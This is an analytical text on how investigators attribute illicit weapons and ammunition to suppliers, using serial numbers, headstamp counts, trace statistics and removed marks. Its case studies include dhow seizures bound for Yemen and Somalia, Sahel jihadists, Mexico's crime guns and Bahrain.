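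Serial numbers cannot rule out that a dishonest storekeeper in Iran sold both the rifles and the sights, but the number of shipments makes this less likely. Navies intercepted 13 suspected cargoes for the Houthis between September 2015 and December 2021, several of them with anti-tank missiles, and a private thief would have needed access to such stores for years. The UN panel said only that the weapons probably came "from government stocks". The evidence that the Monterey's cargo came from Iran is strong, mainly because of the sights and the Iranian-made weapons. The evidence is weaker for individual rifles in Somalia, and none of it shows who in Iran approved the shipments.

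### Three dhows in 2016

An earlier group of seizures includes a cargo probably made in Iran. Conflict Armament Research's *Maritime Interdictions of Weapon Supplies to Somalia and Yemen* (2016) covers three dhows that Australian, French and American warships stopped within about a month, in February and March 2016. CAR never handled the weapons. It had photographs from the Australian and French seizures and a full list of serial numbers from the French one. The US military refused it access to the third seizure.

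The French frigate Provence had found 2,000 assault rifles in new condition, with features typical of Iranian manufacture, and 64 new Iranian sniper rifles with sequential serial numbers. The assault rifles' serial numbers fell into four sequences, which CAR took to be four production batches. CAR inferred that the assault rifles had come from a national stockpile rather than from scattered private sellers. If the identification from photographs is right, this inference needs fewer steps than the one about the Chinese rifles, because new rifles still in factory order, made in the country from which the boat is thought to have sailed, are unlikely to have had an intermediate owner.

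The Australian cargo looked different. CAR saw photographs of only five of its nearly 2,000 assault rifles, and those came from Bulgaria, China, Romania and Russia. One was made in 1977 and another in 1984. A dealer's stock might look like that, but so might an old reserve store, and the same boat carried 100 Iranian-made rocket launchers. The lack of a cluster therefore does not rule out a state supplier. Someone hiding a state's role might send a mixture on purpose, and Bahadur suggests that the organisers of later shipments may have varied the serial numbers for that reason.

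Lot numbers gave CAR a link between the French seizure and Yemen. The Provence had captured nine Russian-made Kornet anti-tank missiles, five of them from lot 02-08. In October 2016 CAR documented another Kornet, this time held by the United Arab Emirates, which was fighting the Houthis. It came from the same lot:

| Serial number | Where found |
|---|---|
| 51035 | Dhow stopped by the Provence |
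| 51174 | Dhow stopped by the Provence |
| 51214 | Yemen, according to UAE forces |
| 51397 | Dhow stopped by the Provence |
| 51426 | Dhow stopped by the Provence |
| 51449 | Dhow stopped by the Provence |

The missile from Yemen has a number between those of the missiles on the boat. CAR mentions this as support for a common source, but it is likely for any missile from the same lot. If someone picked six missiles at random from one lot, the number of any given missile would fall between those of the others two times out of three. The shared lot is better evidence, but its strength depends on how many buyers Russia sold that lot to. Several countries can end up with parts of one lot, as the Yugoslav rockets in Iraq and Syria showed. CAR asked Russia and Iran about weapons that the UAE had shown it, but had received no answer when it published.

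The UAE said its forces had taken the missile from a Houthi position in Taiz province on 29 November 2015, but CAR could not verify this. If the date is right, the missile was in Yemen almost four months before the Provence stopped the dhow, so it must have come in an earlier delivery. The match would then connect two deliveries to one source, which is more useful to an investigator than a match between two missiles from the same boat.

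The main rival explanation is that the Houthis captured the missile from the Yemeni army. The UN's *Final Report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen*, from January 2017, counts against this because it found that the Houthis were using anti-tank guided missiles that Yemen had not owned before the war. But the panel also said that these missiles were coming overland from Oman, and the one from Taiz may have taken that route. A shared lot is evidence of a common source, but it doesn't show how the missile travelled.

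CAR wrote that Iranian entities "may have been involved", though it thought Iranian security forces were probably complicit in at least two of the three deliveries. In January 2017 the UN's political chief told the Security Council that the French and Australian seizures bore "strong similarities" to one reported earlier, according to UN News' *At Security Council, top UN political official outlines status of resolution* (2017). By June the UN Secretariat had examined the French cargo and was confident that the weapons had been shipped from Iran.

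### A machine gun with one known buyer

The French and Australian cargoes also contained a few machine guns that CAR could not identify from its photographs. CAR described them as similar to the RPD, a Soviet light machine gun, and suspected that North Korea had made them. A gun from one boat was numbered 701242 and a gun from the other 709027. Because the numbers were less than 8,000 apart, CAR suggested that the guns came from the same production run and possibly the same supplier. Two guns are weak evidence, and we can't judge whether the gap is small without knowing how many the factory made.

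The model was more useful than the serial numbers. The War Zone's *North Korea’s Wacky Type 73 Machine Guns May Be Entering The Fight* identifies the gun in one of CAR's photographs as a Type 73, an odd North Korean design that takes ammunition from either a belt or a magazine on top. France had reported to the UN that the Provence's seizure included six Type 73s, according to a list quoted in UN Tribune's *New UN Report Alleges Iran Still Transferring Weapons*.

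Only North Korea makes the Type 73, and its only known importer was Iran, which received some around the time of its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Jenzen-Jones (2016), in *Maritime Arms Seizures Point to Iran*, argued from this that both boats had very probably sailed from Iran. A rare model can give a high likelihood ratio because few other sources could have produced the same find, whereas almost anyone could have supplied a common model such as the Kalashnikov. Jenzen-Jones called Iranian origin "a near-certainty" in the version of his article on Armament Research Services' own site and "highly likely" in the version for the Small Arms Survey, though the evidence was the same in both.

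"Only known importer" means that researchers have found no other, and North Korea does not publish its arms sales. The National Interest's *These Funky North Korean Guns Are Turning Up Everywhere* says North Korean advisers may have taken some Type 73s to Zimbabwe in the 1980s. A few guns in Zimbabwe would hardly explain why two boats in the Arabian Sea carried them within a month of each other, especially alongside Iranian weapons. But an unrecorded sale to a closer country would weaken the argument considerably, and researchers could not easily find out about it.

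By then the guns had also spread beyond Iran. Richter's *North Korean Type 73 GPMGs in Iraq, Syria & Yemen* collects pictures of them with Iraqi militias, the Syrian army and a Houthi fighter. Most of these forces had Iranian support, so Iran is a likely common source. But an Iraqi militia that has a Type 73 can sell it or pass it on. The militia would then be the supplier of that shipment, even though the gun originally came from Iran. This is unlikely for the 2016 boats, because a militia clearing out old machine guns would probably not have had 2,000 new rifles in factory order to send with them.

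A rare model can also spread, which makes its supplier harder to identify. In November 2024, photographs appeared of Type 73s, reportedly in Russia's Kursk region, where North Korean troops had been deployed. The Armourer's Bench's *Is Russia Using North Korean Type 73s?* (2024) later added a video of a Russian fighter examining one and a picture of another mounted on a Russian motorcycle. A Type 73 found in Yemen today could have come through Russia, so it is weaker evidence of Iranian supply than the guns the two warships' crews found in 2016.

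## What do counts by calibre, maker and year show, and how do they mislead?

Cartridges have no serial numbers, so investigators cannot look for close runs of numbers, as Bahadur did with the Chinese rifles on the dhows. Instead, a researcher who has photographed several thousand cartridges from an armed group can count them by calibre, maker and year, then compare the results with what the national army and neighbouring groups are firing. Researchers call this ammunition profiling. It lets them use large numbers of ordinary cartridges as evidence, even though most could not be traced individually.

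### From the cartridge to the table

Most of the information comes from the headstamp, the marks on the base of a cartridge case. A typical military headstamp has a factory code and the last digits of a year. Investigators can measure the calibre if the headstamp doesn't give it, and they list cartridges without a headstamp separately. CAR recorded more than 2,000 different headstamps between 2011 and 2024, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Regional profiles of illicit small-calibre ammunition (2015-2021)* (June 2025). Fewer than 8 per cent of them had four or more marks, and very few of those marks were lot numbers. A headstamp therefore usually identifies only the factory and the year, and the factory may have sold that year's output to many buyers.

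*Profiling Small Arms Ammunition in Armed Violence Settings*, a handbook for UNIDIR by Malaret Baldo and Martinez Miralles, recommends building four databases. One holds ammunition that police and soldiers recovered at crime scenes, in raids and at borders. Another holds official records of imports, domestic production and stocks. The other two cover illicit manufacture and interviews with people in affected communities.

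Counts are most useful when researchers compare recovered ammunition with official stocks. Suppose that 30 per cent of a group's rifle cartridges come from one factory and one year (the figures are invented). If the army and the neighbouring groups have none of these cartridges, the group probably has a source of its own. If the same cartridges make up 30 per cent of the army's ammunition, the group is more likely to be getting them from the army, but the table can't show how. When the Small Arms Survey linked cartridges in Turkana to police stocks, the match alone could not show whether an officer had sold a given round, handed it to a herder or lost it. Researchers have to ask people, which is why the handbook includes interviews.

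### Why ammunition reveals recent supply

A group that fights regularly has to keep finding ammunition, because each cartridge can be fired only once. Guns can stay in use for half a century, so the group's ammunition reflects its current sources better than its rifles do. Malaret Baldo and Martinez Miralles add that ammunition tends to be used soon after it is transferred, but they call the evidence anecdotal. It comes from places with high rates of armed violence, most of which are not at war.

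A recent production year narrows the search. If soldiers seize a cartridge in 2020 with a 2019 headstamp, it has had little time to change hands, and investigators need to ask few buyers about it. Such finds are fairly common. The Small Arms Survey (2014) listed 29 samples made since 2010 among ammunition from Côte d'Ivoire, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Syria. An old production year is much less informative, because the year on a headstamp is only the earliest date at which anyone could have supplied the round, and a government can send a group cartridges from a reserve it filled decades earlier.

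A calibre that is new to the area can be even more useful. If no army or police force nearby uses it, the ammunition was almost certainly brought in from elsewhere rather than captured locally, but the calibre doesn't show whether a foreign government or a smuggler supplied it. This evidence weakens once the new weapons have been in the area for a few years, because other groups will have captured some and dealers will stock the cartridges.

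### Four regions compared

For *Regional profiles*, the Small Arms Survey and CAR put together records of 42,031 cartridges from 20 countries and territories.

| | Caribbean | Europe | Central Sahel | Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridges | 1,429 | 6,648 | 12,362 | 21,592 |
| Years | 2016–21 | 2015–21 | 2015–21 | 2015–21 |
| Found | At crime scenes | At crime scenes | With four jihadist groups | With Islamic State |
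| Largest maker | United States, 48% | Germany, 20% | China, 60% | Russia, 25% |
| Second largest | Italy, 16% | Czechia, 18% | United Kingdom, 10% | China, 21% |

Pistol cartridges dominated at the crime scenes, with 9 mm Luger the most common calibre in both the Caribbean and Europe. In the two war zones, rifle and machine-gun calibres made up more than nine-tenths of the cartridges. In all four regions, the newest cartridges were a year old or less when they were fired or seized.

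The table shows that each region has its own mix of ammunition, but not who supplied it. China's 60 per cent share in the Sahel doesn't by itself indicate Chinese sponsorship, since the same reasoning would make Britain the second-largest sponsor. China's share would be evidence about who supplied the groups only if it differed from its share of the ammunition held by others, such as the local armies.

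The counts also make some findings look more certain than they are. Britain's 10 per cent is at most about 1,240 cartridges, which can fit in one or two crates, so a single lucky seizure could put a country in second place. More than 90 per cent of the cartridges from the two war zones had a year mark, but fewer than a third did in the Caribbean and Europe. An average age for cartridges from European crime scenes would therefore cover only the makers that stamp the year, and these may not be typical.

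### Jihadist groups in the central Sahel

In Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, profiling has produced evidence against the idea that a foreign sponsor arms jihadist groups. These groups, loyal to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, have fought the three governments for years. Some people suspect that the two parent organisations send them weapons. Others claim online that foreign powers, especially France, supply them, according to allAfrica's *Where Do Jihadist Groups in the Sahel Get Their Weapons?*.

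Conflict Armament Research (CAR) published a study of the jihadist groups' ammunition in 2024 and a study of their weapons, *Point-Blank*, in April 2025. *Point-Blank* analysed 726 weapons recovered from the groups. CAR could compare these with a much larger collection, because it had documented 5,890 weapons in the region altogether, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Sahel jihadists use captured weapons, drones to expand terror campaigns*. The researchers found no supply source that was available to the jihadists but not to other armed groups in the region, and no evidence that the jihadists could get weapons directly from outside the central Sahel.

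At least a fifth of the weapons had been diverted from eight states. ADF Magazine's *Weapons looted from militaries fuel Sahel jihadist violence* (2025) lists the states as Burkina Faso, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia, Libya, Mali, Niger and Nigeria. Leo Jarry, one of the researchers, told the news agency AFP that the true share was probably higher. That is plausible, because CAR can count a weapon as diverted from a state only if marks or records link it to that state. The last lawful holder of most of the other weapons is unknown.

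News reports went further. allAfrica wrote that the groups arm themselves "largely" by looting their own countries' stockpiles, but a fifth is not enough to establish that. The researchers make a stronger claim about newer weapons, which they think the groups obtained mainly or only by attacking Sahelian forces. But few weapons in the collection were made after 2011, according to a commentary on ReliefWeb's *Point-Blank* page, and many date from the 1960s and 1970s. The older ones had often passed between illicit owners within the region. The claim about newer weapons is therefore well suited to testing whether the groups have a current sponsor, but it covers only a small part of the collection.

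The ammunition fits the same account. Conflict Armament Research's *Stray Bullets* concludes that a significant share of the groups' small-calibre cartridges most likely came from the stocks of certain central Sahelian states. A growing share was less than ten years old when it left lawful custody, as would be expected if the governments were buying new ammunition for the war and losing some of it to the groups. In south-eastern Niger, where the insurgents are linked to Boko Haram, CAR found that 17 per cent of the weapons had come from the stockpiles of Chad, Niger and Nigeria. More than a fifth of the ammunition had come from Nigeria alone, according to Inkstick's *Tracing Illicit Weapons in the Sahel*.

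How strongly does the lack of distinctive weapons count against a sponsor? Suppose that a foreign state had sent weapons that CAR would recognise, and that they made up 1 per cent of the groups' arms. If the 726 weapons were a random sample, the chance that none of them came from the sponsor would be:

0.99^726 ≈ 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,500

If the sponsor's weapons made up only 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 48 per cent. A large programme of distinctive weapons is therefore very unlikely, but a small one could easily have escaped notice. (The calculation is not CAR's, and real seizures are less informative than a random sample, because a sponsor's weapons might all be with one unit that nobody has captured.)

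Counting weapons would also miss a careful sponsor who sent money, or old Kalashnikovs of the kind already common in local markets. Still, the bias in who collected these weapons probably doesn't explain the result. Most came from counterterrorism operations by governments with an interest in playing down their own losses. If those governments influenced what CAR saw, the true share of weapons from their own armies is likely to be higher than a fifth.

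### The Viet Cong's weapons

In the Sahel, the absence of a sponsor's weapons is informative because CAR reported how many weapons it had examined. In 1965 the US government published a list of captured weapons without giving such a total, and the dispute that followed was largely about what the total should have been.

As the United States prepared to bomb North Vietnam, the State Department set out the reasons on 27 February in *Aggression from the North* (1965), usually known as the White Paper. Officials argued that the government in Hanoi directed and armed the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, and called the record "conclusive". An appendix listed communist-made weapons captured in the South, which had been presented in January 1964 to the International Control Commission, the body monitoring the 1954 peace agreement. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records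 that the Department of State Bulletin reprinted the report without its appendixes, so many readers never saw the list.

I. F. Stone, a journalist who published his own weekly newsletter, replied on 8 March. He added up the list and got 179 weapons, among them 72 rifles and 64 submachine guns, collected over about 18 months. He then obtained figures from the Pentagon for all the weapons that American and South Vietnamese forces had captured from the guerrillas:

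| | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured from the guerrillas | 4,800 | 5,400 | 4,900 | 15,100 |
| Lost to the guerrillas | 5,200 | 8,500 | 13,700 | 27,400 |

Stone halved 15,100 to estimate that about 7,500 weapons were captured in a typical 18 months. The 179 weapons were less than 2.5 per cent of that. Averaging changes the result little, since adding up the months that the list actually covers gives about 8,600 weapons and a share of 2.1 per cent. The losses also support his explanation, because the guerrillas had captured 12,300 more weapons than they had lost and could have armed many of their fighters without Hanoi's help.

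Stone did the same with the ammunition. He calculated that the 100,000 Chinese machine-gun cartridges on the list would last a platoon with four guns about 40 minutes. That figure assumes all four guns fire without stopping, which no platoon does, so it makes the supply look smaller than it was. But he was right to ask how the quantity compared with what the guerrillas used.

His 2.5 per cent is only as reliable as the list, which may have been a selection of exhibits. If the South Vietnamese had captured other communist-made weapons and left them out, the real share was higher. The list also ended in January 1964, a year too early to test the State Department's claim that in "recent months" the Viet Cong had received new types of weapon whose ammunition had to come from outside. The appendix would have been much more useful if officials had published monthly counts of all weapons captured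 and of each new type.

Even a complete count by maker would not have identified the supplier. Stone pointed out that a dealer in Alexandria, Virginia, had Soviet, Czech and Chinese guns for sale. A count by maker can also hide a supplier's involvement. Of the 64 submachine guns on the list, 24 were French weapons modified in North Vietnam. A table by maker alone would have grouped these with the weapons left over from French rule, although the modification is better evidence of Hanoi's involvement than a Czech factory mark would be.

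Later that year, New Zealand's government published a White Paper with a much higher figure than Stone's 2.5 per cent. Of 101 weapons captured in the far south on 5 and 6 April 1965, 93 (92 per cent) were Chinese, including all the mortars and rocket launchers, according to *Viet Cong Weapons* (1965) in the Press, a Christchurch newspaper.

Both figures could be correct. The April capture came more than a year after the American list ended. The 101 weapons also probably belonged to one unit or one delivery, so they count for little more than a single observation. *What Guerrilla Warfare Really Means* reports that New Zealand's government thought the Viet Cong's main units were being re-equipped with the latest Chinese weapons, whose ammunition could not be captured in the South. Village guerrillas could have kept their old French and American guns. If so, a single percentage for the whole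 Viet Cong would have hidden the most important change, the re-equipping of the main units.

The small number of intercepted shipments led to a similar argument. The American White Paper described a ship that the South Vietnamese sank with at least 100 tons of military supplies on board. In The Harvard Crimson's *Vietnam*, a reader who thought Stone had made too little of this ship replied that about 80,000 vessels worked the South Vietnamese coast and patrols made 12,000 searches a month, so each vessel was searched on average only 1.8 times a year. A crew that saw a patrol coming could also drop its cargo overboard. Because detection was so unlikely, one intercepted ship is consistent with one shipment or with many.

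Stone regarded Hanoi's support for the guerrillas as common knowledge, but objected that the State Department had proved so little of it. He was right about the evidence that officials chose to publish. They supported even their best argument, the one from new ammunition, with only an assertion.

### Mexican guns "from the United States"

Stone's total was too large for his purpose if the list was incomplete, whereas the total used in the dispute over Mexico's crime guns was too small. In 2009 American politicians said that 90 per cent of the guns recovered in Mexico came from the United States. In June of that year the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gave a figure of about 87 per cent for the previous five years, but it counted only guns that Mexico had seized and the Americans had traced.

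Scott Stewart, an analyst at the private intelligence company Stratfor, called the 90 per cent figure a myth in a February 2011 article, based on the numbers for 2008. Mexican authorities had seized about 30,000 guns that year and sent details of about 7,200 to the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The ATF traced about 4,000, of which 3,480 came from the United States. That is 87 per cent of the guns traced, 48 per cent of those submitted and less than 12 per cent of those seized.

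His 12 per cent is no better as an estimate, because it is right only if none of the untraced guns were American. If all of them were, the share would be 98 per cent. The figures for 2008 show only that the true share was between 12 and 98 per cent. To narrow that range, we need to know how the Mexican authorities chose which guns to submit. Stewart wrote that they did not bother to send guns they recognised as their own army's or police's. If so, they were more likely to submit American guns than others, and the 87 per cent is too high.

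An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Police seize 10,000 guns, of which exactly half come from the United States.

| | From the United States | From elsewhere | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Submitted, if police choose at random (25% of each) | 1,250 | 1,250 | 50% |
| Submitted, if police favour guns that look American (40% and 10%) | 2,000 | 500 | 80% |
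| Of those 2,500, successfully traced (80% and 40%) | 1,600 | 200 | 89% |

In this example, the police send guns to the country most likely to have a record of them, and its officials find their own country's sales more easily than other countries'. Together, these two effects raise that country's apparent share of the guns from 50 per cent to 89 per cent, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

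The general rule is simple if we use odds:

odds among traced guns = true odds × (chance that a US gun is submitted and traced ÷ chance that another gun is)

In the example, a US gun has a 32 per cent chance of being submitted and traced (0.4 × 0.8) and any other gun has a 4 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.4). The ratio is 8, so true odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1 among traced guns. Dividing the odds among traced guns by this ratio gives the true odds. The real figure of 87 per cent means odds of about 6.7 to 1 among traced guns. The true share was about 77 per cent if US guns were twice as likely as others to be submitted and traced, and about 46 per cent if they were eight times as likely. Nobody has published the real ratio, but even 46 per cent would make the United States a very large source.

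The label "from the United States" can also mislead, because the ATF counts a gun if an American factory made it or a dealer legally imported it into the country. That includes a rifle that a cartel's buyer got from a shop in Texas, and also one that an American company sold to the Mexican army and a soldier later sold to a cartel. In the second case the Mexican army was the last lawful holder, so a policy on gun shops would affect only the first.

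### Making a count that can be trusted

The simplest remedy is to record every cartridge and rifle at a site, including the unremarkable ones, so that readers can calculate any share they need. It also helps to report how many separate seizures each figure comes from. If a maker accounts for 10 per cent of the cartridges across 40 seizures, its ammunition turns up regularly, but if that 10 per cent came from a single crate, it may be there by chance.

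Tracing every gun is often too expensive, but a random sample can be quite small. If Mexico had chosen 400 of its 30,000 guns at random, and the ATF had been able to trace them all, the result would have been accurate to within about 5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. That sample would have been a better guide to all 30,000 than the 7,200 guns that officials picked. Some of the 400 would have been untraceable, and an honest report would list them as unknown and keep them in the total. When the ATF gives percentages only for the guns it traced successfully, it leaves the untraced guns out of the calculation.

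Investigators who can't choose items at random can still report who seized the weapons, who decided which ones to show, and what was held back. These details don't remove the bias, but they often show its direction, as with the Sahelian governments that had reason to hide their own losses.

A claim about a sponsor also needs a comparison group from the same place and years, such as the army's stocks, a rival group's weapons or, as in CAR's Sahel study, a large regional collection. Governments that accuse a neighbour rarely publish such a comparison, which would require them to open their own armouries, where an investigator might find the same headstamps.

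## What do missing, removed or false marks show?

Investigators need serial numbers to trace weapons and headstamps to count ammunition, so their usual methods fail when an item's marks are missing, unreadable or false. They can still investigate how the marks came to be that way. If a factory left the marks off, either the manufacturer chose to do so or a customer ordered the goods unmarked. If someone removed a serial number, they did so after the rifle left the factory, and the manufacturer probably wasn't involved. A factory, a smuggler or a dealer seeking a higher price may have added a false mark.

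Marks can also be missing, removed or false for reasons that don't involve a secret sponsor. A factory may not bother to mark its cartridges, a thief may remove a number to hide a theft, and an army may renumber the rifles it receives. Some marks are illegible. The Small Arms Survey's *Across Conflict Zones* (2014) describes Sudanese headstamps from 2009 as especially difficult to decipher.

### Cartridges made without marks

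The same study compared ammunition from seven countries and territories in or just after armed conflict. Researchers found unmarked cartridges in all of them except Libya. The cartridges were of six types:

| Calibre | Case and sealant | Where found | Proposed maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.62 × 39 mm | Brass, red sealant | Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan | Ethiopia (likely) |
| 7.62 × 54R mm | Brass, red sealant | Somalia | Ethiopia (named on packing slips) |
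| 7.62 × 54R mm | Brass, red sealant, slightly different in appearance | South Sudan | Unidentified |
| 7.62 × 54R mm | Copper-clad steel, uneven red sealant, yellow sealant at the neck | Côte d'Ivoire, South Sudan | Sudan (possible) |
| 7.62 × 51 mm | Brass, red sealant | Somaliland | Unidentified |
| 7.62 × 51 mm | Brass, green sealant, three square crimps | Syria | Unidentified |

The red and green sealants are around the primer, the small cap in the cartridge's base that ignites the powder. The crimps are dents that hold the primer in place. Many factories use brass and red sealant, so these features narrow the list of possible manufacturers but don't identify a single one.

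The packaging was more useful. In early 2014, researchers in Mogadishu documented dozens of green boxes of unmarked machine-gun cartridges, with packing slips that named an Ethiopian company, Homicho Ammunition Engineering Industry. The unmarked rifle cartridges from Sudan and South Sudan had no slip naming a maker, but they came in the same kind of white cardboard, 20 to a packet, and the crate from Sudan looked identical to the ones in Mogadishu. Homicho's website also listed both countries as clients. The Survey concluded that Homicho had probably made the rifle cartridges too.

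The Survey could not tell whether manufacturers leave cartridges unmarked to hide their origin or because nobody checks. Homicho does not seem to have been hiding its role, since it put packing slips with its name in the boxes.

Ethiopia is the likely maker of these cartridges, but it may not be the supplier. Rebels in Sudan's South Kordofan state had 1,300 of them and said they had captured them from the Sudanese army. If so, Sudan was the last lawful holder, and nobody supplied the rebels. A rebel group in South Sudan had another 1,300 in identical packaging. Sudan backed that group and may have supplied its cartridges, but cartridges look the same whether they were captured or supplied.

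The case for Sudan as a manufacturer is weaker. In South Sudan, about 200 of the copper-clad cartridges were in a Sudanese-made box, inside the kind of black plastic bags common in Sudanese packaging. UN monitors in Côte d'Ivoire found hundreds more alongside Sudanese ammunition. But the Survey also found Chinese heavy machine-gun cartridges in Sudanese packaging, and thought somebody had probably repacked them after import. A Sudanese box may therefore show only who packed the cartridges. The distinctive sealants are better evidence of the maker, and the Survey was right to call Sudan only a "possible" manufacturer.

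Attributing unmarked ammunition takes many finds. Conflict Armament Research's *The Distribution of Iranian Ammunition in Africa* (2012) attributed unmarked cartridges to Iran using six years of work by several investigators in nine countries. Even marked cartridges can be hard to identify. The Small Arms Survey's specialists could not decide whether eight recent samples from Syria were Iranian or Syrian, because the two countries' products are so similar.

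Chemical comparison may eventually help identify a cartridge's manufacturer when its marks are missing or false. *The characterisation and provenance of ammunition components* (Abdel-Karim, 2018), a Cranfield University study, examined the construction and elemental composition of 7.62 × 39 mm cartridges from known sources. It found enough differences to say "with a degree of certainty" that a round "could have originated" from a particular manufacturer, though this doesn't rule out others. At least 42 manufacturers in 24 countries have made this calibre, so a match means little until a laboratory has compared the cartridge with samples from the other plausible manufacturers. A factory may also change its materials, so the samples need to cover different years.

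### Removed marks in Bahrain

Between 2013 and 2018, Bahraini security forces recovered 90 small arms and light weapons from militants and smugglers. Tim Michetti, who had led CAR's regional operations, inspected them in an assessment for Bahrain's government. His published account, Michetti (2020), in *A Guide to Illicit Iranian Weapon Transfers*, gives these figures:

| | Recovered | Marks removed | Share |
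|---|---|---|---|
| Type 56-1 assault rifles | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Other assault rifles | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Pistols | 52 | 5 | 10% |
| Machine guns | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 90 | 23 | 26% |

Nearly half of the assault rifles had lost their marks. For comparison, marks had been removed from 11 per cent of documented weapons in Nigeria, 14 per cent in Ghana and 36 per cent in South Sudan. Most of the altered weapons in South Sudan were Chinese CQ rifles. According to earlier research, Sudan had supplied these rifles covertly.

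Michetti treats removed marks as a sign of covert supply, in this case by Iran. The reasoning is that a government sending weapons in secret wants to prevent a trace, whereas a militant who buys a rifle has less reason to care about its serial number. But a smuggler or a corrupt storekeeper also wants to prevent a trace. Removed marks point to a state only to the extent that states remove them more often than smugglers and thieves do, and nobody has measured that.

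The Bahraini figures are also weaker than they look. Michetti divided the weapons into an "Iran network" of 26 and a "regional network" of 64. All 23 altered weapons are in the Iran network, but this is partly because he used removed marks as one of the criteria for that group.

The 23 weapons are also not independent of each other. They came from seven cases, and 18 of the weapons came from just two. One was a cache found in the village of Tubli in 2013, with five altered rifles and five altered pistols. The other was a boat stopped in 2015 with eight altered rifles. Within each group, one person could have removed all the marks.

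Other evidence from the same seizures points more strongly to Iran as the supplier. Of the 7,187 rifle and machine-gun cartridges recovered, 79 per cent were Iranian-made. Most of the Iranian ammunition came from two production lots, and the only other public record of cartridges with those headstamps is from the Jihan 1, a dhow stopped in January 2013. A UN panel concluded that the dhow's cargo came from Iran. The boat stopped in 2015 had taken on its cargo from another vessel within Iran's exclusive economic zone, the area of sea where a coastal state controls fishing and drilling. Foreign ships can sail there freely, so the location is consistent with an Iranian source but doesn't prove one. The suspects confessed to training at a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but they confessed to the government prosecuting them, so this is weak evidence unless someone else can confirm it.

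The only machine gun, a Russian-made PKM, had a new serial number, 15PNB00115, stamped over its original marks. The Iranian rifles that the French frigate Provence seized in 2016 have numbers in the same format, such as 15RAC00932. Michetti inferred that the gun had passed through Iranian state stocks. The new number looks like ordinary military stock-keeping, with no attempt to deceive, and it is more informative than any of the removals because it points to a particular owner.

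Conflict Armament Research's *Uncovering links with illicit weapon supplies in the Gulf* (2025) also examined the Bahraini seizures from those years. It found three common features: links with weapons seized at sea, weapons stored with bomb components, and a pattern of removed marks. It also linked the seizures to wider illicit supplies in the Gulf that continued into 2024. Its conclusions support Michetti's but are not independent evidence, because both studies depend on what Bahraini forces seized.

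### What the laboratory recovered

A removed mark can sometimes be recovered. Bahrain's forensic laboratory treated the metal of 13 altered Type 56-1 rifles with a chemical reagent and recovered all their serial numbers. Michetti reports that the rifles came from a single Chinese plant, Factory 66, and that their numbers fell into four groups. He took this as a sign that they came from a state stockpile, though he acknowledged significant gaps between the numbers. Neighbouring numbers within the groups were between 2,308 and 69,228 apart, so they are poor evidence that the rifles came from the same stockpile.

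Investigators who recover a removed number can make an ordinary trace request. The recovered number does not show who removed it or when, since anyone who held the rifle after it left China could have done it.

Whether a removed mark can be recovered depends partly on how the manufacturer applied it. BICC's *SALW Guide 2021 Edition* (2021), an identification guide from a German peace research institute, warns that laser engraving cannot be recovered once removed, and that marks made by electrochemical methods are unlikely to be recoverable. A government that chooses laser engraving because it suits small surfaces may therefore be giving up the recoverable marks that the International Tracing Instrument asks for.

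The laboratory also compared samples of the plastic explosive C-4. Bahraini forces had recovered 275 kilograms of it in 30 cases. All the samples the laboratory could test were chemically similar, and none contained a taggant, an additive that makes the explosive easier to detect. An international convention with 156 signatories requires manufacturers to include a taggant, but Iran has not signed it.

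The missing taggant is consistent with Iranian manufacture, but other countries have not joined the convention either, and old stocks may predate it. The similar composition is also inconclusive, because C-4 is made to a standard recipe. The wrapping is a closer match, because labels on six blocks read lot 2, 2010, the same lot and date as explosive from the Jihan 1. Labels are easier to forge than chemical composition, but these distinguish one production batch from another, which the chemical tests did not.

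### Similar removals in different places

The way marks were removed can sometimes link weapons that have no readable numbers. Suppose investigators find ten rifles of the same model in three countries, and on each one somebody has removed the same two marks, left the same third mark, and slipped with the tool in the same way. The simplest explanation is that the same person or group handled all ten rifles before they were separated.

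CAR has seen a similar pattern with two models of assault rifle, one made in Iraq in 1987 and the other in China in 2011. Over about seven years, its investigators examined numerous examples with removed marks in several West African countries and in Syria. Forces had seized several of each model during terrorist attacks or operations against terrorist groups. Ashley Hamer, a CAR investigator, wrote in Inkstick that the pattern "may indicate" that groups in West Africa and the Middle East share sources of weapons.

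Marks removed in the same way may indicate a link between the groups holding the rifles, but there are other possible explanations. A factory puts the marks in the same places on every rifle of a model, so two people who have never met will damage the same places, and common tools leave similar traces. A dealer might also have altered a whole consignment before selling it to several buyers, in which case the match would connect the rifles to him but would not show any relationship between the buyers. CAR's later study of jihadist weapons in the Sahel found no supply source that other armed groups there lacked. This is compatible with a shared dealer who sells to anyone, but it counts against a channel reserved for jihadists.

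To judge a match, an investigator needs to know how often unrelated weapons look alike once their marks have been removed. So far, there is little research on this. *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country* (Henwood, 2023) describes itself as the first field-based study of such removals in an African state. It covers 126 firearms, mostly Kalashnikov types, that CAR documented over ten years. A collection from one country can show which kinds of removal are common there, but not whether they are common in Syria.

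The mark that someone removes can suggest what they wanted to hide. *The Price of Civil War* (Bahadur, 2022) recorded 20 weapons with government marks among 425 in illicit hands in Somalia. On one Chinese rifle, somebody had removed the serial number but left the Somali army's 2017 stamp. The stamp still showed that the army had owned the rifle, but without the serial number nobody could match it to an entry in the army's register. This would protect a soldier or storekeeper who had signed for it. On a Soviet rifle from the same town, somebody had removed the government mark but left the serial number.

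Dealers in Somalia seem to have little commercial reason to remove government marks. Rifles with these marks had an average asking price of $1,515, about $50 more than other rifles in the south. This makes an insider only slightly more likely than a dealer to have removed marks, because Bahadur could not count rifles whose government marks had disappeared completely.

Removing a mark also fails to hide a weapon's origin if an unaltered example turns up. Bahraini forces recovered three steel-shot grenades of the same type. Somebody had tried to remove the stamp from one, but the other two still had an acronym for Iran's Defense Industries Organization, the state arms manufacturer.

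### Chinese rifles made to look Russian

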